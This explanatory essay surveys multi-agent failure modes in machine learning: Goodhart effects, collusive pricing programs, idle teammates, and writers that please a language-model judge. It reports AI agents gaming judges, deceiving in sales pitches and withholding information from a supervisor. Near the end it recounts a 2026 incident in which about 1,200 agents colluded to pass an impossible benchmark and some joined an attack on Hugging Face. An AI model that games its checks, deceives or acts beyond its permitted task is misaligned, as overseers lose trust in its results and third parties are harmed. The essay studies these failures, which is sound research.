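*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2019) describes five kinds of multi-agent failure. It defines such a failure as one in which an agent that could have done well causes a bad outcome for itself because of what other agents do. This can happen without malice and without the whole system breaking down.

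The first problem is *accidental steering*, in which agents together push a system somewhere that at least one of them did not anticipate. In one of Manheim's models, each agent i controls a number xᵢ and uses it as its metric. All the agents share a goal G, which depends on the total S = x₁ + … + xₙ and a threshold T:

G = a + S if S ≤ T, and G = a − S if S > T.

Suppose a = 0 and T = 10, and three agents each start with a metric of 3. Each can then raise it to 4.

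| Agents that move from 3 to 4 | Total | Shared goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 9 |
| One | 10 | 10 |
| Two | 11 | −11 |
| All three | 12 | −12 |

Every agent improves its metric by a third, but the goal falls from 9 to −12. Any one of the changes alone raises both the metric and the goal, so an engineer who tested it that way would have approved it. Once all the changes are in place, undoing one raises the goal only from −12 to −11, so the engineer might conclude that this change contributed little to the fall.

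These agents share a goal, unlike the two selfish cars, but none of them can see the others' numbers. Each number stays close to its usual range and only the total moves outside its own, so the extremal variety of Goodhart's law can occur even when no single agent does anything extreme.

Manheim compares the model to fishing fleets that each watch their own waters while their total catch drives the fish population to collapse. He also describes two simple pricing programs on Amazon that reacted to each other until an ordinary biology book cost tens of millions of dollars. For example, if one program always charges 30 per cent more than the other, and the other always matches the new price, a 50-dollar book passes 11 million dollars after 47 rounds.

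*Coordination failure* occurs when agents with compatible goals clash. Manheim models this as a contest in which each agent's share of a resource is proportional to its bid. Suppose two laboratories have 10 units of money each and compete for time on a telescope. Each gets half the time whether they both bid 1 or both bid 5, but bidding 5 leaves each with only 5 units for research instead of 9. Manheim's own example is the effort that scientists put into grant applications instead of research. He argues that even agents with identical goals can overspend like this if they fail to coordinate.

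### When another agent wants you to fail

Steering and clashing can happen among well-meaning agents. The remaining failures on Manheim's list involve an opponent and a victim.

In *adversarial optimisation*, the opponent understands how the victim chooses and arranges things so that the victim's choice serves the opponent. The two can have no contact at all. Suppose a shopping program picks the listing with the highest score, which is the product's quality plus an irrelevant quantity X, such as the length of the description. A seller has four possible listings of equal quality, one for each combination of X (+1 or −1) and the seller's profit (+2 or −2).

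The seller deletes the two listings in which X and the profit have opposite signs. One remaining listing earns 2 and the other loses 2, so the average profit is still zero. But the shopping program then picks the listing with X = +1, and the seller earns 2. Without the deletions, two listings would have tied for the program's choice, one earning the seller 2 and the other losing 2. Manheim and Garrabrant associate this pattern with Campbell's law, which holds that people corrupt a social indicator once others use it for decisions.

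Manheim's real examples include electricity markets where a program sets prices by known rules. The owner of several power plants can schedule maintenance to move the price, as Enron legally did. Traders can also make purchases to lure others into following.

*Input spoofing and filtering* corrupts the victim's evidence. Spoofing supplies false evidence, as when a trader places orders and cancels them before anyone can accept them, or a shop writes its own reviews. Filtering hides some of the true evidence, for example by moving revealing trades to a private exchange, so it works even where nobody can forge data.

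In *goal co-option*, the opponent goes further and controls the computer or data the victim depends on. It can rewrite the victim's reward function, intercept its output or change the labels in its training data. Manheim cites an attack in which a limited number of false labels severely worsened the performance of a common type of classifier.

### Are these failures unavoidable?

Manheim argues that multi-agent failures are "in some senses" unavoidable because every model simplifies. An agent has to model its surroundings, including other agents that are modelling it. If its model is simpler than the system, it cannot control that system perfectly. Poker illustrates how complex such systems can be. In Texas Hold'em without betting, two players can face about 2.8 × 10¹² situations. Even a simplified form of betting raises this to around 10¹⁸, roughly as many as four players would face without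 betting.

However, imperfect control can mean a slight loss or a disaster, and we cannot tell from the argument which to expect. When Manheim wrote, a poker program had already surpassed human players at the two-player, no-limit game, although it was far from fully solving it. In the threshold model, a rule that no agent may go above 3.3 keeps the total below 10, and agents can follow it without modelling one another. But someone must know the threshold, and Manheim notes that people often discover such limits only by crossing them.

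Manheim also gives an example of a guarantee that works: engineers understand the physics of driving well enough to write rules that keep self-driving cars from hitting one another. Elsewhere he says that designers may be able to mitigate many of the failures without eliminating them. So the argument supports the modest claim that no method will prevent every failure in every complex system. The paper offers no data for its stronger prediction that the problems will become intractable if designers put them off, and Manheim described the failures seen by 2019 as minimally disruptive.

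The paper acknowledges that its list mostly covers pairs of agents, or groups whose members are individually harmless, and leaves out groups that coordinate to manipulate a system. Its definition of failure widens this gap because it counts only agents that damage *their own* outcomes. If three sellers together keep prices high, or three reviewers approve one another's bad work, they all benefit, and the harm falls on a customer or an employer who may not be an agent in the model.

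### The teammate who does nothing

Experiments with learning agents have produced some failures that fit these categories and others that don't. One of the oldest worries is about team rewards. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) described a "lazy agent" problem, in which one agent learns to do the job while its teammate learns to do nothing.

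A shared reward can discourage an agent from learning, because a learner's early attempts are usually bad. Sunehag and colleagues give the example of a two-player football team rewarded for the number of goals it scores. Once one player is the better scorer, the team tends to score less when the other shoots, so the weaker player learns not to shoot and never improves.

The experiments on this problem used small grid worlds with two agents, each of which saw only a few squares around it. In a task called Fetch, the agents carry objects from one side of the map to the other. The team scores 3 points when an agent picks up an object and 5 more when it delivers it. The best plan is for one agent to pick up an object while the other drops one off. On one of the maps, the only way across is a narrow corridor, where an unskilled agent can block a competent partner. An idle agent stays out of the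 way and still receives the full 8 points for each of its partner's deliveries.

Sunehag and colleagues compared several designs on seven two-agent tasks, with ten training runs for each combination. Training the pair as a single agent often failed, as did training each agent separately on the team reward. Their own design, which learns to express the team's expected score as a sum of one part per agent, did much better. But on the Fetch map with one corridor, even this design produced lazy agents unless the two agents shared neural network weights. When they shared weights and each agent also had a label identifying its role, they learned the task perfectly.

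This kind of laziness is not quite gaming, because the lazy team scores lower than it could. The team reward is an accurate criterion, but the problem is that each agent can learn little from it about its own contribution.

Later results make the problem of idle teammates look less general. *Avalon-M1* (2026), which trains language-model agents on one collective reward with no individual credit, notes that a standard learning algorithm trained only on the team reward matched more elaborate methods on StarCraft tests in work from 2020 to 2022. The agents in those tests also shared their parameters, which would explain why none fell behind, since whatever one agent learns, all of them learn. But idle teammates have reappeared among language models. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) traces them to the formula used in training, and *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based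 Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists them among the recurring failures of such teams.

### Opponents who make each other look for bugs

Competition puts a different kind of pressure on a reward. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained agents at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek in a simulated room with movable boxes and ramps. One to three hiders played against one to three seekers. At each step, the hiders received 1 point if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 point otherwise, while the seekers received the opposite. Agents got no direct reward for using the boxes or ramps. For the first 40 per cent of each game, the seekers could not move and neither side scored.

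| Games played | New strategy |
|---|---|
| At first | Seekers chase and hiders run |
| About 25 million | Hiders push boxes together and lock them in place as a fort |
| About 100 million | Seekers climb over the walls on ramps |
| About 110 million | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them there |
| 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the fort |
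| Later | Hiders lock every box before they build |

The researchers had expected the sequence to end with the locked ramps. The next step, which they called "box surfing", depended on a detail of the simulator. An agent moved by applying a force to itself, whether or not it was standing on the ground. If it stood on a box and held on to it, the force moved both of them. OpenAI wrote that it had not known the environment supported some of the agents' strategies.

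Whether box surfing counts as gaming depends on the goal. Seekers were rewarded for keeping the hiders in sight, and those that surfed did find them. But surfing would not meet the goal of learning skills that work in a real room, because nobody can propel a box by standing on it and pushing on themselves.

A lone agent that has solved its task has little reason to keep searching the simulator for flaws. These agents had opponents who kept improving, and surfing became worth discovering because the ramps were locked. The opponents then closed the loophole by locking the boxes, without help from the researchers.

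Opponents cannot be relied on to close every loophole. Packt Hub, a technology site, lists other tricks that OpenAI reported. For example, hiders used flaws in the contact physics to remove ramps from the play area, and seekers ran at a ramp against a wall to launch themselves upwards. In rare cases, hiders took a box and ran away with it endlessly. The researchers deducted 10 points from agents that strayed too far.

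The score did not help in spotting any of this, because hide-and-seek is a zero-sum game and its rewards cannot show whether both sides are improving or neither is. Baker and colleagues report that the hiders' reward kept falling even after they had learned to lock the boxes, probably because small teams often ran out of time to lock them all. The researchers instead tracked the agents' progress by measuring how far objects moved and counting how many the agents locked. They repeated the training three times. Fewer of the strategies appeared when the rooms varied less.

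### Prices that stay high without an agreement

Unlike the agents in hide-and-seek, whose interests were opposed, competing firms share some interests, because they all earn more when prices are high. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) asked whether pricing programs would learn this on their own.

Their programs used *Q-learning*, one of the simplest forms of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table with an estimate of the long-run profit from each price in each situation. It usually charges the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes it tries another at random. After every round, it corrects one entry. Here a situation is the pair of prices that two firms charged in the previous round. With 15 possible prices, there are 225 situations, so the table has 3,375 entries.

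In the standard version, each product costs 1 to make. If the firms charge p₁ and p₂, firm 1 sells to a fraction of customers equal to

q₁ = e₁ / (e₁ + e₂ + 1), where eᵢ = exp((2 − pᵢ) / 0.25),

and the 1 in the denominator stands for customers who buy nothing. The next table works out the consequences when both firms charge the same.

| Price | Profit of each firm | Customers who buy nothing |
|---|---|---|
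| 1.473 (Nash equilibrium of a single round) | 0.223 | 6% |
| 1.775 (average learned price in a later replication) | 0.322 | 17% |
| 1.925 (price a monopolist would choose) | 0.337 | 27% |

At the learned price, the firms earn more than 85 per cent of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would bring. Each firm still has an incentive to undercut the other. If one dropped its price to 1.62 while the other stayed at 1.775, it would earn 0.353 in that round and its rival would earn 0.237.

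Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each experiment. The pricing programs consistently settled on prices well above the one-round equilibrium and somewhat below the monopoly price. Nobody had told them to collude, and they could communicate only through their prices. The effect weakened with more firms but remained substantial with three or four.

High prices alone might have meant that the programs were bad at maximising profit, so Calvano and colleagues tested for collusion by forcing one program to undercut the other for a single round. Its rival cut its price too, and then both gradually returned to their old prices. The researchers interpreted this as punishment followed by forgiveness, which economists regard as the mark of real collusion.

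Each program in this market meets its owner's criterion, and arguably the owner's goal as well. The failure appears only when we judge the market as a whole, because customers depend on competition between firms to keep prices down. An outside observer would be pleased to see two learners cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, but here their cooperation harms customers.

### Do the programs really punish each other?

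In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs and confirmed both the high prices and the response to undercutting. The rival cut its price in 1,013 pairs, and prices returned to their former pattern in 1,006. The researchers then stopped the learning and examined the finished programs.

Several findings count against punishment as the explanation for the high prices. When the researchers forced a program to *raise* its price to the monopoly level, which is the opposite of cheating, the rival responded with a price cut in 960 pairs. In 914 pairs, prices returned to the same pattern from every possible starting point, so the return after undercutting is no evidence of why it happened. The programs also failed to deter more profitable cheating. The single-round cut that Calvano and colleagues had used was unprofitable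 in 92 per cent of pairs, but an agent that planned the best possible reply to its partner's fixed rule would have gained 17.5 per cent on average, and high prices survived because neither program had found that reply.

The last test paired programs from different training runs, as cross-play tests do for cooperative agents. On a scale where 0 is the equilibrium price and 1 the monopoly price, programs that had trained together reached 0.669, while those from different runs reached 0.134, a drop of 80 per cent. The high price was thus a convention specific to the pair, like the lever on which two agents happen to settle in the ten-lever game. Calvano and colleagues had already found something similar. When they exchanged partners and let the learning continue, profits fell sharply and then partly recovered over tens of thousands of rounds.

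*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) describes studies in which programs with too little memory to make threats still reached high prices if they did not explore enough. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) shows that Q-learning firms can reach high prices with positive probability and then keep them forever without communicating. It also gives an explicit bound on the probability of reaching those prices.

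This matters for predicting what better programs would do. Calvano and colleagues argued that the high prices deserve regulators' attention because the programs were close to optimal, and firms would soon abandon software that missed available profit. If a program can gain 17.5 per cent by deviating, a smarter rival might do so and bring prices down. But *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) found that a more advanced class of algorithms can learn to set high prices using rules that are best responses to each other. This happened in only some runs, but in those runs a smarter rival would gain nothing by deviating.

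### From the simulator to the petrol station

Sceptics doubt that the simulated results carry over to real markets, partly because of the choice of algorithm. Most of the experiments use Q-learning, but *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) says there is no evidence that it is particularly widespread in commercial pricing. Firms seldom disclose which algorithms they use, so the objection is hard to confirm or refute.

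*Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, reports that colluding pricing programs make smaller profits when they can choose among more finely spaced prices. Profits also fall quickly as the number of firms grows, although in one study they were still slightly above the competitive level with ten firms. When that study matched a slow learner against a faster one, the faster program exploited the slower one instead of colluding with it. Real competitors rarely have identical software, so this result may be more relevant than those from experiments with identical programs.

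The most difficult obstacle to collusion by Q-learning programs is the time they need to learn it. Calvano and colleagues' programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle, though prices began to rise much earlier. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* puts the figure at a million rounds and compares it with German petrol stations, where prices change about once an hour. At that rate, a million rounds would take 114 years. A firm could train its program in a simulator first, but the program would then face unfamiliar competitors in the real market, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that coordination mostly collapses between programs that weren't trained together. At one change an hour, even 10,000 rounds of relearning to coordinate would take 14 months. Newer algorithms learn much faster, which weakens this objection but doesn't remove it, because they too have shown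 collusion only in a stylised market.

The best evidence from outside the simulator that pricing software affects competition also comes from petrol stations. *Learning to Charge More* cites a 2024 study which found that pricing software raised margins only in places with more than one station. If the software had only improved estimates of demand, stations without a nearby rival should have gained too. This suggests that the software weakened competition. The finding does not show which algorithms the stations used, or whether the programs punished undercutting, failed to learn to undercut, or reacted to one another in some other way.

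*Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* points out that these explanations make no difference to customers, because the harm comes from the price. They matter a great deal in law, however. *Learning to Charge More* reports that coordination without communication is generally lawful and that the cases that have reached American courts involved actual agreements. In one, sellers of posters on Amazon had agreed on prices and written code to carry out the agreement. A regulator that looked only for agreements would miss the programs in the simulations, and one that looked for punishment could miss many of them too. Prohibiting high prices as such would catch them, but also firms whose prices are high for other reasons. *Learning to Charge More* mentions a proposal that avoids this choice, in which the regulator statistically audits the data that a pricing program collects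 to check whether its behaviour is plausibly non-collusive.

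## What happens when teams of language-model agents are given a score to reach?

The pricing programs received their criterion only as a number. Language-model agents receive much of theirs in words, such as "write a chess program" or "improve this essay", and another language model often judges the result. They can therefore miss the goal in more ways: by misunderstanding the task, by leaving it to a teammate, or by writing whatever the judge rates highly. A single model can also fail in some of these ways, so teamwork is not necessarily the cause when a team fails.

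### Unclear jobs and missing checks

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,642 records of runs by seven multi-agent systems. In one of these, ChatDev, the agents imitate a software company, playing roles such as chief executive, programmer and reviewer and passing the work along in conversation. Other systems solve mathematics problems or operate everyday apps.

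Human experts read about 150 records and listed 14 kinds of failure. Three of the experts labelled the same records separately and revised the definitions until they largely agreed. OpenAI's model o1 then applied the definitions to the full collection. Agreement was 0.88 among the humans and 0.77 between o1 and the humans, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

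| Group | Share of failures | Kinds of failure, with their shares |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating finished steps (15.7), not knowing when to stop (12.4), disobeying the task description (11.8), losing the conversation history (2.8), disobeying the role description (1.5) |
| Coordination | 32.3% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2), drifting off the task (7.4), not asking for clarification (6.8), restarting the conversation (2.2), ignoring another agent (1.9), withholding information (0.85) |
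| Checking | 23.5% | Checking wrongly (9.1), checking too little or not at all (8.2), stopping too early (6.2) |

The first row includes some failures that bad instructions didn't cause. An agent may repeat a finished step even when its instructions were perfectly clear. Disobeying a description and not knowing when to stop account for 25.7 per cent of failures, and even these are not always caused by a poor description. For example, a user clearly asked ChatDev for a chess game that accepts standard chess notation, but it wrote one that required board coordinates. Better checking could have caught the mistake, but ChatDev's reviewing agents tended to check superficial matters, such as whether the code would compile.

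Cemri and colleagues tried two repairs on ChatDev without changing the underlying model, and tested them on 32 programming tasks. The original system produced 8 working programs (25.0 per cent). Clearer role descriptions, which allowed only a senior agent to end a discussion, raised that to 11 (34.4 per cent). A different workflow, in which the agents kept revising until the agent acting as chief technology officer approved the result, raised it to 13 (40.6 per cent). These differences are only a few programs, so the evidence for either repair is weak, and most of the programs still failed.

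Cemri and colleagues observe that multi-agent systems often gain little over single agents on popular benchmarks. Their list of 14 kinds of failure also suggests that a single agent could fail in most of the same ways. Only three kinds need a second agent by definition: overstepping a role, ignoring another agent and withholding information. In one case of withheld information, an agent knew that an app required a phone number as the username but did not tell its supervisor, which kept failing to log in. Together the three kinds make up about 4 per cent of the failures. Teamwork probably contributes to a larger share, because the labels record what went wrong and not why. For example, an agent may repeat a finished step because no other agent told it that the step was done.

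*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives clearer examples of how teamwork can add errors, from teams of agents that estimate probabilities. In one case, agents criticised one another's estimates until they abandoned a correct minority view. In another, later agents in a chain turned thin evidence into a confident forecast without checking the evidence. A single agent can also be overconfident, but giving in to a majority requires a team.

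In each of the seven systems Cemri and colleagues studied, the agents share an orchestrator and workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) looks at agents that have different principals and keep some information private. It finds several failures with no counterpart on Cemri and colleagues' list, such as never discovering that another agent has a needed capability. All percentages that break failures down by cause are rough. When *MAESTRO* (2026) gave failed runs to three additional judge models, the judges disagreed about the causes.

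### Work left to a partner

A team can also fail because one member stops contributing. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* studied a pair of agents in which a planner lays out the steps of a problem and a reasoner carries them out. Training rewarded both for a correct final answer. After training, the reasoner often returned an empty response or copied the planner's text. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the pair scored 75.0 before training and 74.4 after.

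To measure each agent's influence, the researchers hid one of its messages from the model's attention and recorded how much the next message changed. Both agents contributed substantially at the start, but the reasoner's influence shrank during training.

The training formula caused this by dividing each run's learning signal by its number of turns. If two runs both reach the right answer, one in two turns and the other in four, each turn counts for one half in the short run and one quarter in the long run. Training therefore favours short conversations, and conversations in which one agent does nothing useful tend to be short. Telling the agents not to give trivial replies raised the score to 75.6. Removing the division, rewarding influential steps and letting the reasoner discard its earlier work raised it to 78.4.

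The planner and the reasoner are the same network with different instructions. Sharing parameters seems to have kept teammates from going idle in some of the earlier reinforcement-learning tests, but it did not here. The formula would also push a single model towards short runs, but that model could not leave the work to a partner.

The reasoner gained nothing by being idle, but the agents in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) do. *Moral hazard* here means that an agent's effort is hard for others to see, and that the agent bears the whole cost of it but gets only part of the benefit. In Malenfant's game, each of two agents chooses from a list of options with visible values, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only the agent's partner can find out which one, by paying a fee k and giving up a small task of its own worth 0.35 points. The partner can then post a warning.

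In one experiment, Malenfant scripted the partner so that the team succeeded if the tested agent checked and failed if it did not. Success was worth 1 point to the pair, and the tested agent received a share α of it. Checking pays the agent if

α > 0.35 + k.

With a fee of 0.10, the agent gains from checking only if its share is more than 45 per cent. At 40 per cent it loses 0.05 by checking, although the pair gains 0.55. The table shows how often three models checked when their own gain was close to zero.

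| Model | Checking loses it 0.05 | It breaks even | Checking gains it 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 68.9% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 2.7% | 99.8% |

This failure happens because the agents share the reward. An agent working only for itself would keep the full one-point reward and would gain by checking at any fee below 0.65.

Not every model followed its own interest so closely. With a scripted partner, Claude Fable 5 checked in 97.9 per cent of the decisions in which it stood to lose by checking, although it answered every question about the payoffs correctly. Opus 4.8 checked in 46.3 per cent of them. In their visible reasoning, both models sometimes acknowledged the loss and put the partner's safety first. But when both agents chose freely, Fable 5 checked in only 55.6 per cent of cases with no fee and 5.6 per cent with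 a fee of 0.15, and its team never succeeded at any fee.

Malenfant also let an optimisation program rewrite the models' instructions to raise the game's score. With Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, team success rose from 22.2 to 100 per cent, but the rate of checking fell from 51.1 to 0.3 per cent. In the standard version of the game, the unsafe option always had the highest visible value, and the new instructions relied on that pattern. Team success dropped to 12.5 per cent when Malenfant removed the pattern, and to zero when he reversed it.

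The criterion rewarded safe choices but didn't specify how the agents should find them. If the top option were always unsafe, avoiding it would be a perfectly good method. The agents got a perfect score while giving almost no warnings, which is a failure if the goal was for them to warn one another. This particular failure didn't require multiple agents, since a single agent that had to pick safe options could have learned the same pattern.

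### The essay that only the judge liked

In many systems, a writer produces a draft, a judge scores it and gives advice, and the writer revises. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) tested this arrangement on personal essays from college applications. The same model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, was both writer and judge. The judge scored grammar, depth, detail and style from 1 to 10 and gave an overall score. The writer revised each essay five times.

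The researchers also hired 23 people with humanities backgrounds to mark the essays by the same written standards. Three of them read each version, and nobody saw two versions of the same essay. With GPT-3.5, the judge and the humans gave the original essays similar marks. The judge's marks then rose well above the humans', and in the last round the humans' marks fell. Both sets of marks kept rising only for grammar and punctuation.

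Pan and colleagues tested whether the judge was simply lenient towards text written by a model by giving the essays to another copy of GPT-3.5 that had not seen the conversation. That copy's marks stayed close to the humans', so the inflation came from the repeated exchange. The inflation also depended on how much context the writer and the judge shared. When they could see different numbers of earlier rounds, the gap between the judge's marks and the humans' was no longer statistically significant, even though one of them had more information.

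Pan and colleagues suspect that two copies of a model with the same history misread the marking standards in the same way, so the judge rewards the writer's mistakes. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes a general version of this risk, "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs. The explanation is plausible, but Pan and colleagues did not test a writer and a judge built on different models. Both models they used are now old, and the effect was weaker with GPT-4, whose essays the human readers liked better in the later rounds.

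A later experiment shows why such studies need a version without the judge. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026), a model transcribed tables, received comments from a judge and tried again, eight times in all. Average quality on one collection of tables fell from 0.792 to 0.772, where 1 is a perfect transcription. It fell by the same amount when the researchers replaced the judge's comments with an instruction to improve the previous attempt, so a single model revising its own work would have done just as badly. On a second collection, quality did not change significantly overall, although many individual transcriptions got better or worse.

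A judge can prevent this kind of decline if it can stop the revisions. *Refine-n-Judge* (2025) compared a system that revised text without any check with one in which a judge ended the process when a revision made the text worse. The system with the judge won up to 72.5 per cent of the comparisons. Its advantage appeared after several rounds, when unchecked revisions had had time to make the other system's text worse.

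The danger grows when the writer is trained on the judge's marks for a long time. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a writer model was trained on a judge's answers to questions about its solutions. Its accuracy improved at first and later collapsed, while its reward kept rising. The writer had learned to produce wrong solutions that would get a "Yes" from the judge. Giving the judge the correct answers to 1 per cent of the problems prevented the collapse.

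Improving the judge's instructions may not be enough. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a self-improving agent that discovered, without any hint, that its judge responded to certain keywords. Using those words was easier than doing more precise work. The researchers also adjusted another judge, which rated code quality, over six rounds to match expert ratings of 54 software projects. Rewriting the content of its marking guide in rounds two to five did not help, and the only improvement came from a rule about the order in which the judge produced the parts of its answer.

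The judges in these last two studies are proxies, like the points in the boat race. They do not compete with the writer or try to mislead it, and a single learner is enough to exploit them. Pan and colleagues' result is different because the same judge gave more reliable scores when it took no part in the conversation.

### When the judges are colleagues

Another option is to let the agents rate one another. *Agents-as-Peers* (2026) had 12 agents set tasks, answer them and mark one another's answers. On two standard tests of truthfulness and school mathematics, the peer marks closely followed the agents' actual accuracy, and on the truthfulness test they followed it better than the agents' marks for themselves. But the peer marks also depended on things that should not matter, including the order of the answers, whether the judge could see who had written them, and how severe the judge was.

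Most of those faults can also affect an outside judge, but a judge on the same team is subject to further influences. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) compared model judges' blind ratings with their ratings of the same answers when they could see context from peers. It found that the context changed the ratings by an amount that varied from judge to judge.

If high marks decide which agent gets the next job, an agent can improve its chances by marking its rivals down, and two agents can improve theirs by praising each other. *When Reviews Gate Access* (2026), which examines collusion and sabotage in simulated peer review, argues that rules of this kind turn reviewers into competitors. A judge with no work in the contest has neither motive. Accurate marking by peers with nothing at stake is therefore weak evidence of how they would mark if the results affected them.

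### Honesty and sales

Agents can also compete for an outside audience. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) simulated competition for sales, votes and social media readers. A model received a true description, such as an Amazon product listing, and wrote two messages based on it. GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 characters, then chose between them.

El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, with two methods. The first taught the model to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred, and the second also taught it to predict the audience's comments. The researchers then compared each trained model with its untrained version on new products, candidates and news stories. GPT-4o checked the messages for false or misleading claims, and human evaluators validated its checks. The table below gives the results of the second method.

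| Contest and model | Trained model's win rate | Deceptive messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

In five of the six rows, the trained model won more often and deceived more often, despite instructions to stay truthful. In one example, a trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone when the product description did not mention silicone. The exception is the last row, where Llama won more readers while spreading less disinformation.

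The paper's best-known figures, 6.3 per cent more sales and 14.0 per cent more deceptive marketing, come from different training methods. With the first method, Llama's win rate in sales reached 56.3 per cent and deception rose by 5.7 per cent. With the second, the win rate was 55.9 per cent and deception rose by 14.0 per cent, a relative increase equal to about three more deceptive pitches in every thousand. Qwen's disinformation on social media rose much more, by 188.6 per cent, or about 31 more posts in every thousand.

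Deception and success did not rise in fixed proportion in these results. With the first method, Qwen's deceptive pitches rose by 57 per cent, from 0.91 to 1.43 in a hundred, but its win rate in sales stayed at 50.1 per cent, which is practically no gain. When El and Zou asked people to choose between pitches from the trained and untrained versions of Llama, the participants preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 cases. This confirms that the training made the pitches more persuasive, but not that the false claims persuaded people, since very few of the pitches contained any.

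The experiments also do not show that *rivals* make agents dishonest. The two competing messages in training came from the same model, and no other seller adapted to them. Training a single model on customers' approval, without a competitor, might have had the same effect, much as the essay writer learned to please its judge. In a real market, an honest seller may lose customers to a dishonest one and then have a reason to copy it. El and Zou's simulation does not include this effect of competition.

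### Twelve hundred agents and an impossible test

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of computer-security tasks. The instructions allowed an agent to pass only by exploiting one specified weakness in a program, but the benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs cannot be exploited that way. The agents were supposed to work separately. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them made contact and worked together to get passing scores, and that about 700 joined an attack on the company Hugging Face. Some volunteered for experiments that could help the others but risked their own scores. OpenAI's own report, as summarised in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), found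 that 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed were among the hardest 22 per cent.

A lone agent with an impossible task may also try to cheat, and many of these agents had started to do so before they found one another. But a lone agent gains nothing from an experiment that ends its own run. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. They saw little free-riding, even though each agent had its own score and there was no team reward. Some of the agents that made sacrifices had little to lose, because they believed they had already spoiled their chances of passing. Training may also have encouraged the agents to cooperate. One researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases.

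## How can each agent's reward be made to serve the whole?

A designer who trains the agents also chooses what to reward each one for. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, Wolpert and Tumer (1999) asked how to choose these rewards so that agents that each pursue only their own reward achieve a high score, G, for the whole system. Their answer requires agents that learn reasonably well and rewards with two properties, factoredness and learnability, but it doesn't require a detailed model of the system.

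### The right direction and a clear signal

Rewards are *factored* if any change in one agent's behaviour, with the others held fixed, raises that agent's reward exactly when it raises G. The two cars' own payoffs add up to the total but aren't factored, since a car that joins the other on the Autobahn gains 1 point but lowers the total by 2. Wolpert and Tumer point out the same problem in rush-hour traffic, where the total improves whenever everybody's journey improves, but drivers who each try to improve their own journey still jam the road.

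In a factored system, the agents are in a Nash equilibrium exactly when none of them can raise G by changing only its own behavior. Such an equilibrium may not reach the highest possible G. For example, two robots that both slow down to avoid a collision score 1, and neither can improve on this alone, but they would score 2 if both swerved left.

*Learnability* measures how sensitive an agent's reward is to its own actions compared with the actions of the other agents. A team reward is factored by definition, since every agent receives G, but its learnability falls as the team grows. Suppose G is the sum of the agents' separate contributions, and each contribution varies by about 1 point from run to run while the agents experiment. An agent that finds a way to contribute 1 more point has to detect that gain despite a variation of about √(n − 1) points from its n − 1 teammates. This variation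 is 1 point with one teammate and 10 points with a hundred, so the agent on the larger team needs about a hundred times as many trials to be equally sure that the new action is better.

In general, no reward can be both perfectly learnable and perfectly aligned with the goal of the whole system. A perfectly learnable reward would depend only on the agent's own action. But whether car 1 should take the Autobahn depends on where car 2 is, so a reward that ignored car 2 would sometimes favor the choice that is worse for the system.

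### Subtracting the team without the agent

The *difference reward* keeps the direction of the team reward and removes much of the noise. Write aᵢ for agent i's action, a₋ᵢ for everyone else's, and c for a fixed default action, which often means that agent i is absent. Then

Dᵢ = G(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − G(c, a₋ᵢ).

If agent i switches from aᵢ to another action bᵢ, the second term stays the same, because agent i's action does not appear in it. The change in the reward is therefore

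G(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − G(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ),

which is also the change in the team's score. So the difference reward is exactly factored, whatever default the designer picks. The default does affect learnability. In the example where G is a sum, subtracting the team without the agent leaves only the agent's own contribution, and the teammates' noise disappears. Wolpert and Tumer named this reward the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film whose hero sees what the world would be like without him.

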